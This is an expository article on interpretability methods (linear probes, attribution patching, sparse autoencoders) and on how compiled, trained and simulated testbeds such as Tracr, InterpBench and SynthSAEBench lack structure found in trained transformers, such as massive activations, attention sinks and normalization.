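# Structure in trained transformers that toy and compiled testbeds lack, and how it breaks interpretability methods

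## The transformer and three families of interpretability method

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Nobody knows the full inner workings of a large language model, so researchers can't check their explanations against a known answer. They therefore often try out their methods on a testbed, which is a small network or a generator of artificial data whose internal structure they know because they put it there. For instance, *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a short human-readable program into the weights of a working transformer, so that an experimenter can compare a method's findings with the program. A method can pass such a test and still fail on a trained model, because trained transformers contain structure that the testbed lacks. Two trained networks can also differ this much from each other. *On the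 Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks a network's internal activity into a long dictionary of candidate concepts, with identical settings to the language model GPT-2 and the protein model AlphaFold3. Nearly every dictionary entry came into use on GPT-2, but on AlphaFold3 72% of the entries never activated on any input, because a handful of dimensions had large, almost constant values.

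### Inside a pre-norm transformer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own.

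Each layer has two blocks, an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Write $H_i$ for the stream at all positions before block $i$, with one row per token, and $F_i$ for the block's computation. In the "pre-norm" layout of most current language models, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out for the Llama family, the update is

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(H_i)).$$

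Norm is LayerNorm or RMSNorm, which divides each token's vector by a measure of its own size. Its place in the formula matters. The block receives a rescaled copy, while the stream itself goes on to the next block at full size. Applying the update repeatedly gives

$$H_{i+1} = H_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{Norm}(H_j)).$$

Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can separate out what each block added. But no term in the sum decays on its own, so if an early block adds a very large number to one dimension, it stays there until a later block cancels it. After the last block, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

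Attention moves information between positions. A layer runs several attention heads side by side. In each head, position $t$ produces a query vector $q_t$, and every position $j$ up to and including $t$ offers a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. All of these are linear projections of the normalized stream. With $d$ for the length of the query and key vectors, the head gives position $j$ the weight

$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

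and adds a projection of $\sum_j a_{tj} v_j$ to the stream at position $t$. This formula is the softmax, and its weights are positive and sum to one at every position. A head therefore cannot attend to nothing. Three tokens that each score −10 still get a third of the attention apiece, exactly as they would if each scored +10.

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It projects the normalized vector into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function there, and projects the result back down. In the Llama design, the hidden layer is typically three or four times as wide as the vector.

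Elhage and colleagues worked with toy models of at most two layers. Most of their analysis left out the feed-forward blocks, and they set normalization aside as a rescaling that adds complexity but changes little. They also noted that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, gives the same model, so on their account no single dimension has a special status. This is a useful way to think about a transformer, but in trained models a few dimensions often stand out from the rest.

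### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations, the numbers inside it while it processes an input, to predict some property of that input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the idea to Alain and Bengio in 2016. For an activation vector $x$, the probe computes

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where the researcher fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ on labelled examples, usually by logistic regression. To look for sentiment, say, one records the stream at some layer for a thousand favourable reviews and a thousand unfavourable ones, fits the probe, and tests it on reviews that it has not seen. If a stream had just two dimensions and the fit gave $w = (1.5, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$, a review with activation $(2, -1)$ would score 1.5 and count as favourable. The score is the signed distance from the probe's boundary multiplied by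 the length of $w$, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) explains.

Probes work best when the dimensions of $x$ have comparable scales. This is because researchers usually add an L2 penalty, a term in the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to stop a probe from memorizing its training set. Suppose one dimension varies by about 100 from input to input and another by about 1. Changing the score by one point requires a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension and 1 on the small one, so the penalty is ten thousand times higher for using the small dimension. The probe will therefore rely more on the large dimension, even where the small one carries the property more cleanly.

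The usual remedy is to standardize, which means subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) standardizes a 2,560-dimensional stream because of the penalty, and stores the scaling with each probe to reuse on new data. But according to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), most earlier studies trained probes on raw activations. The same paper points out that standardizing cannot change whether a separating boundary exists, because a linear probe can absorb any rescaling into its weights and offset. Scale does affect which boundary training finds.

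Scale also matters when a method pools over tokens. The Gemini work includes a probe that averages its scores over all tokens, and a single token whose vector is hundreds of times longer than its neighbours' can dominate that average. The distillation study averages activations over only the last eight tokens of the prompt.

### Attribution: patching and direct effects

A successful probe shows that a layer carries some information, but not that the model uses it. Attribution methods try to identify what the model uses by estimating how much each component (a head, a neuron, or a whole block) contributes to a particular output.

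The reference method is activation patching. Take two prompts, "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and let the score $M$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". One component has activation $a$ on the France prompt and $a + \delta$ on the Italy prompt. The researcher runs the France prompt again, overwrites $a$ with $a + \delta$, and lets the later layers recompute. The component's effect is

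$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a).$$

If the score drops from 4 to 1, the effect is −3, and the component evidently carries much of the information about which country the prompt names. This measurement is exact for that swap, but it needs a separate run for every component on every prompt. That takes a lot of compute when a single layer has tens of thousands of components, as in the larger models that *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) studies.

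Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a linear estimate,

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta,$$

where $\nabla_a M$ is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the activation changes. One backward pass through the network supplies the gradient for every component at once. The whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, note.

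The estimate is good only if the score changes at a nearly constant rate all the way from $a$ to $a + \delta$. A one-number example shows how badly this can go. Let $M(a) = \max(0, a)$, with $a = -1$ and $\delta = 3$. The true effect is 2. The gradient at −1 is zero, so attribution patching reports no effect at all. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the general error as

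$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{higher-order terms},$$

where $H$ here is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, a measure of curvature. The natural guess is that the curvature comes from the component's own nonlinearity. They found otherwise. For feed-forward neurons, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). So inspecting a component tells a researcher very little about whether to trust its estimate. The trouble mostly sits downstream.

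*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared attribution patching's estimates with exact patching and found that they correlated weakly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice too large overall. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that make the method miss components with real effects, though it still beat the other fast approximations they tried. The errors are also unevenly spread. In a small GPT-2 example from Zhang and colleagues, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Attribution patching thus seems to be a decent first screen that is badly wrong about a few components, which are hard to identify in practice.

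Direct logit attribution has a narrower target: a component's effect on the output along the straight path, ignoring anything that later layers do with its contribution. Let $r$ be the final residual stream and $c$ the part that one component added. Baroni and colleagues define the true direct effect as the change in the logits when one subtracts $c$:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \mathrm{Norm}(r)\,W_U - \mathrm{Norm}(r - c)\,W_U.$$

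Direct logit attribution approximates it by

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \frac{c}{s(r)}\,W_U,$$

where $s(r)$ is the scale that the final normalization computed for the full stream. (The formula leaves out normalization's mean subtraction and learned parameters, which one can fold into the neighbouring weights.) If $s(r)$ is 2 and the component's output has a product of 6 with the "Paris" column of $W_U$, the component gets credit for 3 logits. The linearity assumption is in the denominator. Subtracting $c$ would change the scale too, and the formula holds it fixed.

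### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need labels, and attribution needs someone to decide in advance what the components are. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to find the meaningful units without either. The motivation is that networks seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, by storing them as overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder and decoder are

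$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Its row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the direction it reads and its column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction it writes. The bias $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ shifts the input before encoding and shifts the output back afterwards, $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ raises or lowers the bar for each latent to switch on, and $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero. In an ideal case, the activation on the token "Paris" might come out as $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ plus 3 times a "city" direction plus 2 times a "France" direction, with every other latent at zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ while keeping $z$ sparse, and there are three common ways to keep it sparse:

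- An ordinary ReLU, which zeroes negative values, with an L1 penalty $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$ in the loss. The penalty also pushes down the latents that ought to be on, so the SAE underestimates their strength. Researchers have to fix the length of the decoder columns as well, since otherwise training could dodge the penalty by making the latents tiny and the columns long.
- TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and zeroes the rest. It needs no penalty.
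- JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes anything below it. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained these SAEs with a penalty on the number of active latents (L0), so the strength of an active latent costs nothing.

All three build in the assumption that a real feature is off most of the time. One of the GPT-2 dictionaries that Gao and colleagues trained has 131,072 latents and allows 32 of them per token, so the average latent is on for one token in 4,096. That sparsity suits a feature like "France" much better than a feature like a token's position in its sentence. Every token has a position, so a latent that tracks it repeatedly takes up one of the 32 places.

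SAEs also depend on tokens having vectors of similar length, because the loss counts squared error in absolute units. If one token's vector is ten times as long as another's and the SAE gets both wrong by 10% of their length, the longer one adds a hundred times as much to the loss. Gao and colleagues found that the first token's vector in GPT-2 Small is more than ten times as long as the others through most of the network, and scaled every input to unit length before training. Without some correction, the share of variance explained, which is the standard measure of quality, can become close to meaningless. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations. Nearly all of that variance lay along one direction, and the SAEs left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained.

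### Five structures in trained transformers

Qwen's dominant direction comes from massive activations, which are extreme values, often hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, in a few dimensions of the residual stream on a few tokens. An outlier dimension is a fixed dimension that is unusually large on most or all tokens, regardless of the text, like those Simon and colleagues found in AlphaFold3. Attention sinks are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their content. The sink is usually the first token, which in many models is a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker. Positional and other densely active features are directions that the model uses on a large fraction of tokens, and a latent counts as dense when it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Normalization is part of the model's design, while the other four arise from training. It makes each component's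 effect depend on the size of everything else in the stream.

All five can be called "nuisance structure" because they change a method's results although the method's designers were not looking for them. The structure is a nuisance for the method, but the model may still need it. Position is one example. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that a model has to track how far it is into a sentence to predict the full stop.

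## What compiled, trained and simulated testbeds contain

A testbed must contain massive activations, attention sinks or normalization to reveal that a method has trouble with them. Whether it contains them depends mostly on how its makers got their ground truth. Some write a transformer's weights by program. Others train a small transformer until it follows a circuit (a set of components that together carry out a task) that they chose in advance. Others generate activation vectors from a formula, without a transformer.

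### Compiled transformers

Tracr, a compiler built by Lindner and colleagues, compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP variable has one value per token position. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as a feed-forward block does. A select-aggregate operation works like an attention head. Its selector marks which positions each position reads from, and its aggregate step averages the values at those positions.

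The running example is a program called `frac_prevs`, which computes at every position the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It first marks each token as "x" or not, then selects all positions up to and including the current one, and then averages the marks over that selection. Tracr turns this into weights in six steps:

1. It builds a graph of the program with one node per operation.
2. It works out every value that each variable could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are.
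3. It translates each operation into a block from a hand-written library. Elementwise operations become feed-forward blocks that act as lookup tables or piecewise linear approximations. Selectors become the query and key weights of attention heads.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that each one runs after the blocks it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, and reserves that subspace through the whole depth of the model.
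6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled `frac_prevs` model has a 14-dimensional stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, as one-hot codes for the token and its position (a 1 in the matching dimension and 0 in the others), plus a constant `one` that equals 1 everywhere. Of the remaining two, one marks whether the token is x and the other holds the answer. Given the input BOS, x, a, c, x, a feed-forward block writes a 1 into the mark dimension at both x's, and an attention head then writes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 into the answer dimension at the four tokens after BOS. The other two blocks do nothing and exist only because the architecture alternates attention and feed-forward blocks. Every number in the stream lies between 0 and 1, and anyone who knows the program can label every dimension.

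This is about as clean as a transformer gets, partly because Lindner and colleagues removed layer norm from the standard implementation. In the example, the right answer is 1/2 at both the "a" and the final "x", but the "x" also has a 1 in the mark dimension, so its vector is longer (about 2.06 against 1.80). Dividing each vector by its own length would turn the same answer into 0.28 at the "a" and 0.24 at the "x". Without normalization, the answer stays at exactly 1/2, and a component's direct effect on the output is the plain product that direct logit attribution assumes.

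Two of the other structures have counterparts in the model. The `one` dimension is nonzero on every token, like an outlier dimension, but it is no larger than any other active entry. Position is also represented, by a set of dimensions of which exactly one is active on each token. If a program contained a numerical variable with very large values, its dimension would also hold very large entries, but these would be the program's own data, and an experimenter would know exactly what they meant.

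### The BOS token as a default target

The closest match is with attention sinks. RASP allows a selector to pick nothing, and the average is then 0. With softmax, an attention head has no such option. Lindner and colleagues therefore made a BOS token compulsory and used it as the default target: a head attends to BOS when it has nothing else to select. They build this into the matrix that combines the head's query and key weights,

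$$W_{QK} = 100\,\bigl(\tilde{W}_{QK} + \beta\, x_{\mathrm{one}}\, x_{\mathrm{bos}}^{\top}\bigr).$$

Here $\tilde{W}_{QK}$ gives selected tokens a score of 1 and the rest 0, $x_{\mathrm{one}}$ is the unit vector along the constant dimension, $x_{\mathrm{bos}}$ is the unit vector along the dimension that flags the BOS token, and $\beta$ is 1/2 or 1. Every position has a 1 in the constant dimension, so every query raises the BOS token's score by the same amount.

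With $\beta = 1/2$, a selected token scores 100, BOS scores 50 and an unselected token scores 0. If the selector picks even one token, BOS gets a share of about $e^{-50}$, which is effectively zero. If it picks none, BOS scores 50 more than every other token and gets nearly all the attention. With $\beta = 1$, BOS ties with the selected tokens and gets the same share as each of them. Tracr uses this to count the selected tokens. If a selector picks $w$ tokens, BOS receives $1/(1+w)$ of the attention, and the next feed-forward block recovers $w$ from that fraction.

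So Tracr's BOS token does one of the jobs that people attribute to attention sinks, which is to absorb attention that a head has no other use for. Lindner and colleagues say that they chose it for practical reasons and remark that real models sometimes behave similarly. The resemblance stops at the behavior, however. Tracr gets its extreme attention scores from a factor of 100 in the weights, while the BOS token's own vector holds ordinary ones and zeros, with none of the extra length of the first token's vector in GPT-2 Small. Tracr's BOS also takes attention only where the program calls for it. The head in `frac_prevs` always has at least the current token to select, so BOS gets nothing there. (If it did take an equal share, the answer at "a" would come out as 1/3 instead of 1/2.)

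A method for reading attention patterns could therefore be tested on sink-like attention in a Tracr model, at least in programs with empty selections, but a probe or an SAE trained on the same model would never receive a token with an abnormally long vector.

### How much a compiled test is worth

Lindner and colleagues describe a test on compiled models as a "minimum bar" rather than a full validation. Compiled models will always be simpler than trained ones, and a method could exploit that simplicity, for instance by relying on each feature having its own dimension. Rotating the residual stream would hide this particular regularity without changing what the model computes.

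They also tried to make the models more realistic by training a single matrix, with the other weights frozen, to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The `frac_prevs` model went from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss in performance. In an eight-dimensional version, the matrix kept the mark and the answer mostly in dimensions of their own and dropped the tokens that the task doesn't need. A compressed sorting model also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It seemed to have replaced the one-hot code for a token's target position with a single number. Compiled models are useful because the compiler's labels are an exact ground truth, and for this compressed model they no longer were.

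*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides compiled models for 121 RASP programs, some generated by language models and others handwritten. Thurnherr and Scheurer used language models because writing RASP by hand is slow, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 57 of 101 test programs. Most programs in the set use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, and the largest compiled model has 2.7 million parameters. They recommend the set for testing methods but not for developing them, because Tracr's weights are far sparser than trained weights and have a different matrix rank. They argue that a method that works on trained transformers should also work on Tracr models, so a failure on Tracr is informative even though a success may not be.

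That argument is mostly right but not conclusive. Lindner and colleagues note that a method might depend on features that real models have and compiled models lack. A trivial example is a probe that divides each dimension by its standard deviation. Tracr's constant dimension has a standard deviation of zero, so the probe divides by zero unless the code handles that case. It would be silly to reject the probe for this reason.

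### Small transformers trained to follow a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted models with a known circuit and weights learned by gradient descent. They started with a high-level model, usually a Tracr transformer, and an untrained low-level transformer with up to four heads per layer. They paired each head or feed-forward block in the high-level model with one in the same layer of the low-level model. The low-level model has more heads than the circuit needs, so some of its components have no partner.

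The training uses interchange interventions. As in activation patching, a value from the run on a "source" input replaces the corresponding value in the run on a "base" input. Suppose the high-level model adds three numbers by first computing $a+b$ and then adding $c$, and that the base input is (2, 3, 4) and the source input is (10, 20, 30). Replacing the base run's intermediate sum, 5, with the source run's, 30, changes the output to 30 + 4 = 34. If the low-level model also outputs 34 when the experimenter overwrites the partner component with its value from the source run, then that component carries the intermediate sum.

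Gupta and colleagues call their procedure strict interchange intervention training. For each pair of base and source inputs it makes three updates:

1. Pick a component of the high-level model, make the swap in both models, and penalize the low-level model for any difference between the two outputs.
2. Pick a low-level component that has no partner, make the swap there, and penalize the model if its output is no longer the correct answer for the base input.
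3. Run the low-level model on the base input with no swap and penalize wrong answers.

The second update is what makes the method strict. An earlier version, from 2022, leaves it out, so the components without partners can take over part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues found this in models they trained without the second update. They included it when training their 16 main models, and continued until the models made no errors on the validation set under either kind of swap.

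Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, suspected that two spare components could still compensate for each other if training only ever disturbed one at a time. So they swapped a random half of the spare components at once and merged the three losses into one update. InterpBench adopted these changes for the 69 models it added later. Anders and Garriga-Alonso also trained models in which several circuits share a feed-forward block, hoping to get neurons that respond to unrelated things, as neurons in language models do. They did not get to check whether such neurons appeared.

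InterpBench now has 86 models, all of them small. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs, and the last implements a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Add new models*, by iarcuschin, one of the benchmark's makers, lists the models' settings in a table. The model that doubles each number in a list reads at most ten tokens and has 384 parameters. Its stream has only four dimensions, so it is hard to say what would count as an outlier dimension. One of the larger Tracr-derived models has a 120-dimensional stream and 345,600 parameters.

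The paper leaves open whether these models use normalization, but the same table offers evidence. It lists "LNPre", a form of LayerNorm, for a version of the Mary-and-John model trained on next-token prediction. The field is blank for the Tracr-derived models, so they almost certainly have no normalization, which fits, since the Tracr models they imitate have none either. This means that in nearly the whole benchmark, nothing rescales a component's contribution on its way to the next block.

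One result in InterpBench seems to resemble, on a small scale, the structures in large models. The strict loss penalizes a spare component only when a swap changes the output. It never penalizes a component that adds the same vector on every input, because swapping one copy of that vector for another changes nothing. InterpBench tests for such constant contributions by setting components to zero. In most models, zeroing most of the spare components had no effect. But in the model that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median spare component changed the answer on 75% of inputs. Replacing a spare component with its average output had almost no effect in any model, as expected if the contribution is constant.

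Gupta and colleagues give two compatible readings of this result. The circuits may not be entirely correct, or zeroing may be an unreliable test because it pushes the model into states it never reaches on its own. Either way, whether a spare component matters in these models depends on how one removes it, and a method that zeroes components will give results that conflict with the official ground truth. Even averaging is not always safe for many components at once. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the spare components of the trained `frac_prevs` model with their averages, none of its answers stayed within 0.05 of the correct value, although 84% stayed within 0.25.

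### What the realism checks could detect

Gupta and colleagues base their claim that InterpBench is realistic on two comparisons with "natural" transformers, which they trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way.

The first comparison is of weights in models for the `frac_prevs` task. It uses KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far the histogram of each model's first feed-forward output matrix is from that of a naturally trained model. The Tracr model scored 6.87 and the InterpBench model 0.16.

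The second compares behavior under ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits. ACDC tests the connections between components and discards those whose effect falls below a threshold. Gupta and colleagues ran it at several thresholds, replaced everything it discarded with average activations, and measured the model's accuracy. They correlated these accuracies with those of the natural model. Over five tasks, the average correlation was 0.80 for InterpBench models and 0.57 for Tracr models.

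Both checks show convincingly that InterpBench models are less strange than Tracr models. They are much weaker evidence that the models resemble a language model, for several reasons:

- The natural transformers are as small as the models under test and learned the same toy tasks. If small transformers on toy tasks do not develop massive activations, then neither side of the comparison has any, and the match tells us nothing about them.
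- A histogram pools every entry of a matrix and ignores where each one sits. Shuffling the entries would destroy the computation and leave the histogram unchanged. A few extreme weights feeding a single dimension would also barely register.
- Neither check looks at the activations themselves, for example at how long the vectors are, how the variance is spread over dimensions, or where the heads attend.
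- Models trained without the strict loss, which do not properly implement their circuits, did slightly better than the InterpBench models on both checks (0.12 and 0.86). Gupta and colleagues consider these differences too small to support a claim. Still, checks that cannot separate a model with the right circuit from one with leaks will probably miss subtler differences too.

Training to perfection may also have shrunk the gradients in these models, which Gupta and colleagues found to be very small. They suggest the small gradients as a reason why plain attribution patching did badly on the benchmark. If they are right, the benchmark could make a gradient-based method look worse than it is on ordinary language models, whose gradients may not be so small.

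They describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on these models will not be faithful on a state-of-the-art one. This is close to Lindner and colleagues' minimum bar. The benchmark paper does not test SAEs, because a model that performs one task has too few features for the results to mean much.

### Simulated activations

To test SAEs, researchers usually simulate a transformer's activations instead of running one. This practice goes back to the toy models of superposition that a team at Anthropic introduced in 2022, which are tiny networks that have to store several sparse features in fewer dimensions and then recover them. In the classic case, five features share two dimensions. These models showed that superposition can arise and what it looks like geometrically. But they have no tokens, attention or normalization, and toy experiments on SAEs have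 often used fewer than ten features, all independent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, scaled the idea up. Their generator first decides which features are on. It draws a vector $g$ of correlated Gaussian numbers and switches on feature $i$ if

$$g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the feature's firing rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A feature with a rate of 0.4 has a threshold of 0.25, while one with a rate of 0.0005 has a threshold of 3.29. Each active feature then gets a strength, and each inactive one gets zero:

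$$c_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ set the feature's typical strength and spread, and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. A hierarchy adjusts these strengths. "Golden retriever" can be on only if "dog" is on, and features under the same parent exclude each other. Finally, the generator adds everything up:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i d_i + b.$$

The vectors $d_i$ are the true feature directions, which a good SAE should recover, and $b$ is a fixed offset.

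The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the hierarchy covers 10,880 of those features. Firing rates follow a power law from 0.4 down to 0.0005, and typical strengths run from 5 to 4. About 34 features are on in an average sample. The offset has length 0.5. The activation vectors have an average length of 28 with a standard deviation of 5. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose these two values to match layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small open language model.

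These settings imply that the data contains practically no extreme tokens, since a vector ten times the average length would be about 50 standard deviations above the average. The data has nothing like a strong outlier dimension either, because the offset is less than 2% of a typical vector's length. The most frequent feature also shifts the average, by about 0.4 × 5 = 2 along its own direction, but it varies by about 2.5 along that direction, so it is not nearly constant. Researchers who want large, nearly constant dimensions like AlphaFold3's in synthetic data have to add them deliberately.

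Under the generator's power law, roughly the 15 most frequent features fire on between 10% and 40% of samples, so an SAE that recovers them will have some dense latents. But even the most frequent feature is off 60% of the time, and the ReLU prevents negative strengths. The generator therefore has no feature that is always present, as a token's position is in a language model. It also has no direction that represents one thing when positive and another when negative, which a language model may have. Because it draws every sample separately, there are no sequences, and so no positions or attention.

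Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list several limitations: real features may not be single linear directions, the correlations and hierarchy are simplified, and nobody knows the right settings because nobody knows the true features of a language model. They reasonably add that real networks may contain phenomena that no one has thought to model, but the list also omits outlier dimensions and massive activations, which are already known. Their experiments varied the data in six ways (the amount of superposition, the strength and rank of the correlations, the firing rates, the spread of strengths and the depth of the hierarchy), but none enlarged the offset or added extreme samples. The toolkit lets users change any part of the generator, so at least the larger offset would be easy to try.

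Their main argument for the benchmark holds even if the benchmark is incomplete. The synthetic data satisfies the assumptions behind SAEs by construction, so an SAE design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. They also found that the data reproduces several patterns known from SAEs on language models, such as supervised probes detecting features more accurately than SAE latents do. This suggests that superposition, correlation and hierarchy are enough to produce those patterns. But it gives no reason to expect that an SAE that does well on this data will also handle a large constant offset or a few tokens with enormous activations.

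### The testbeds side by side

In the table, "P" marks what the testbed's makers state in a paper or in published settings, and "C" marks what follows from how the testbed was built. "Not reported" means the structure could have arisen during training, but the makers published no measurement of it.

| Testbed | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions | Attention sinks | Positional and dense features | Normalization |
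|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr and TracrBench | Absent, unless a program variable itself takes very large values (C) | A constant dimension of ordinary size (P) | BOS as default target, with an ordinary vector (P) | One-hot position codes (P) | Removed (P) |
| InterpBench | Not reported | Not reported; some spare components seem to add constants (P) | Not reported; inputs follow Tracr's format with BOS (C) | Position embeddings (P); dense features not reported | Apparently none in Tracr-derived models; LayerNorm in a next-token model (P) |
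| Toy models of superposition | Absent (C) | Absent (C) | Absent, no attention (C) | No positions (C) | Absent (C) |
| SynthSAEBench | Absent; lengths are 28 ± 5 (P) | A weak offset of length 0.5 (P) | Absent, no attention (C) | No positions; about 15 features fire on 10–40% of samples, never negative (C) | Absent, no network (C) |

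## Massive activations on a few tokens

The simulated activation vectors in SynthSAEBench all have a length near 28. In a trained language model, one token's vector can be a hundred times as long as its neighbours', because a few of its dimensions hold massive activations. Mingjie Sun, Xinlei Chen, Zico Kolter and Zhuang Liu named the phenomenon and gave the first systematic description of it in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), though earlier work had reported outlier values in transformers. They found that the values barely depend on the input and occur mostly on the first token and on delimiters such as full stops and newlines. The same tokens also receive a lot of attention.

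### How the values enter and leave the residual stream

Sun and colleagues (2026), a different group, tracked the three largest entries of the residual stream from block to block in Llama and Qwen models. These entries jump early, stay level through most of the network and drop back near the end. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, adds the extreme values, and block 62 cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, the jump comes at block 14 and the cancellation at blocks 70 and 72.

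In between, the values stay in the residual stream because what the middle blocks add to these dimensions is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than what is already there. A probe or SAE at almost any middle layer therefore receives the same enormous values, while one near the output may not.

Delisle and Tan measured the consequence in Pythia-160M by computing the share of activation variance along the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance. PC1's share was 10% after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 6% after the final normalization. In randomly initialized copies of the model, it stayed between about 4% and 5% at every layer, so training produces the dominant direction.

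### Why the same dimensions spike together

Sun and colleagues traced the jump to the SwiGLU feed-forward block that the Llama and Qwen models use. This block makes two projections of its normalized input $h$, passes one of them through a smooth gate, multiplies the two entry by entry and projects the product back down:

$$F(h) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\bigl(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}h)\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

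For large positive $x$, SiLU returns almost exactly $x$. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that the gate changes little on the tokens that spike, so they leave it out. Each output dimension $k$ is then a sum of products of two linear functions of $h$, which is a quadratic form:

$$F(h)_k \approx \sum_i W_{\mathrm{down}}^{(k,i)}\,(w^{\mathrm{gate}}_i \cdot h)(w^{\mathrm{up}}_i \cdot h) = h^{\top} S_k h.$$

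Here $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. In most output dimensions, no eigenvalue of $S_k$ stands out. In the dimensions that spike, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is far larger than the rest, so only the part of $h$ along the matching unit eigenvector $s$ counts:

$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k (s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $h$. The last step holds because RMSNorm gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$. (The paper prints $\lambda_k \sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ here, which looks like a misprint.) Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions. A vector in a random direction has a $d\cos^2\theta$ of about 1, so the block adds roughly $\lambda_k$. A vector that points exactly along $s$ gets 4,096 times as much.

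The spiking dimensions all have nearly the same $s$, which explains most of the pattern. A token whose vector points close to $s$ makes all of these dimensions spike at once, and their values keep fixed ratios. If two of the dimensions have eigenvalues of 0.4 and −0.1, the second always receives minus a quarter of what the first receives, however closely the token's vector aligns with $s$. Only a few dimensions spike because few of the matrices $S_k$ have such an eigenvalue, and only a few tokens cause spikes because few vectors point close to $s$.

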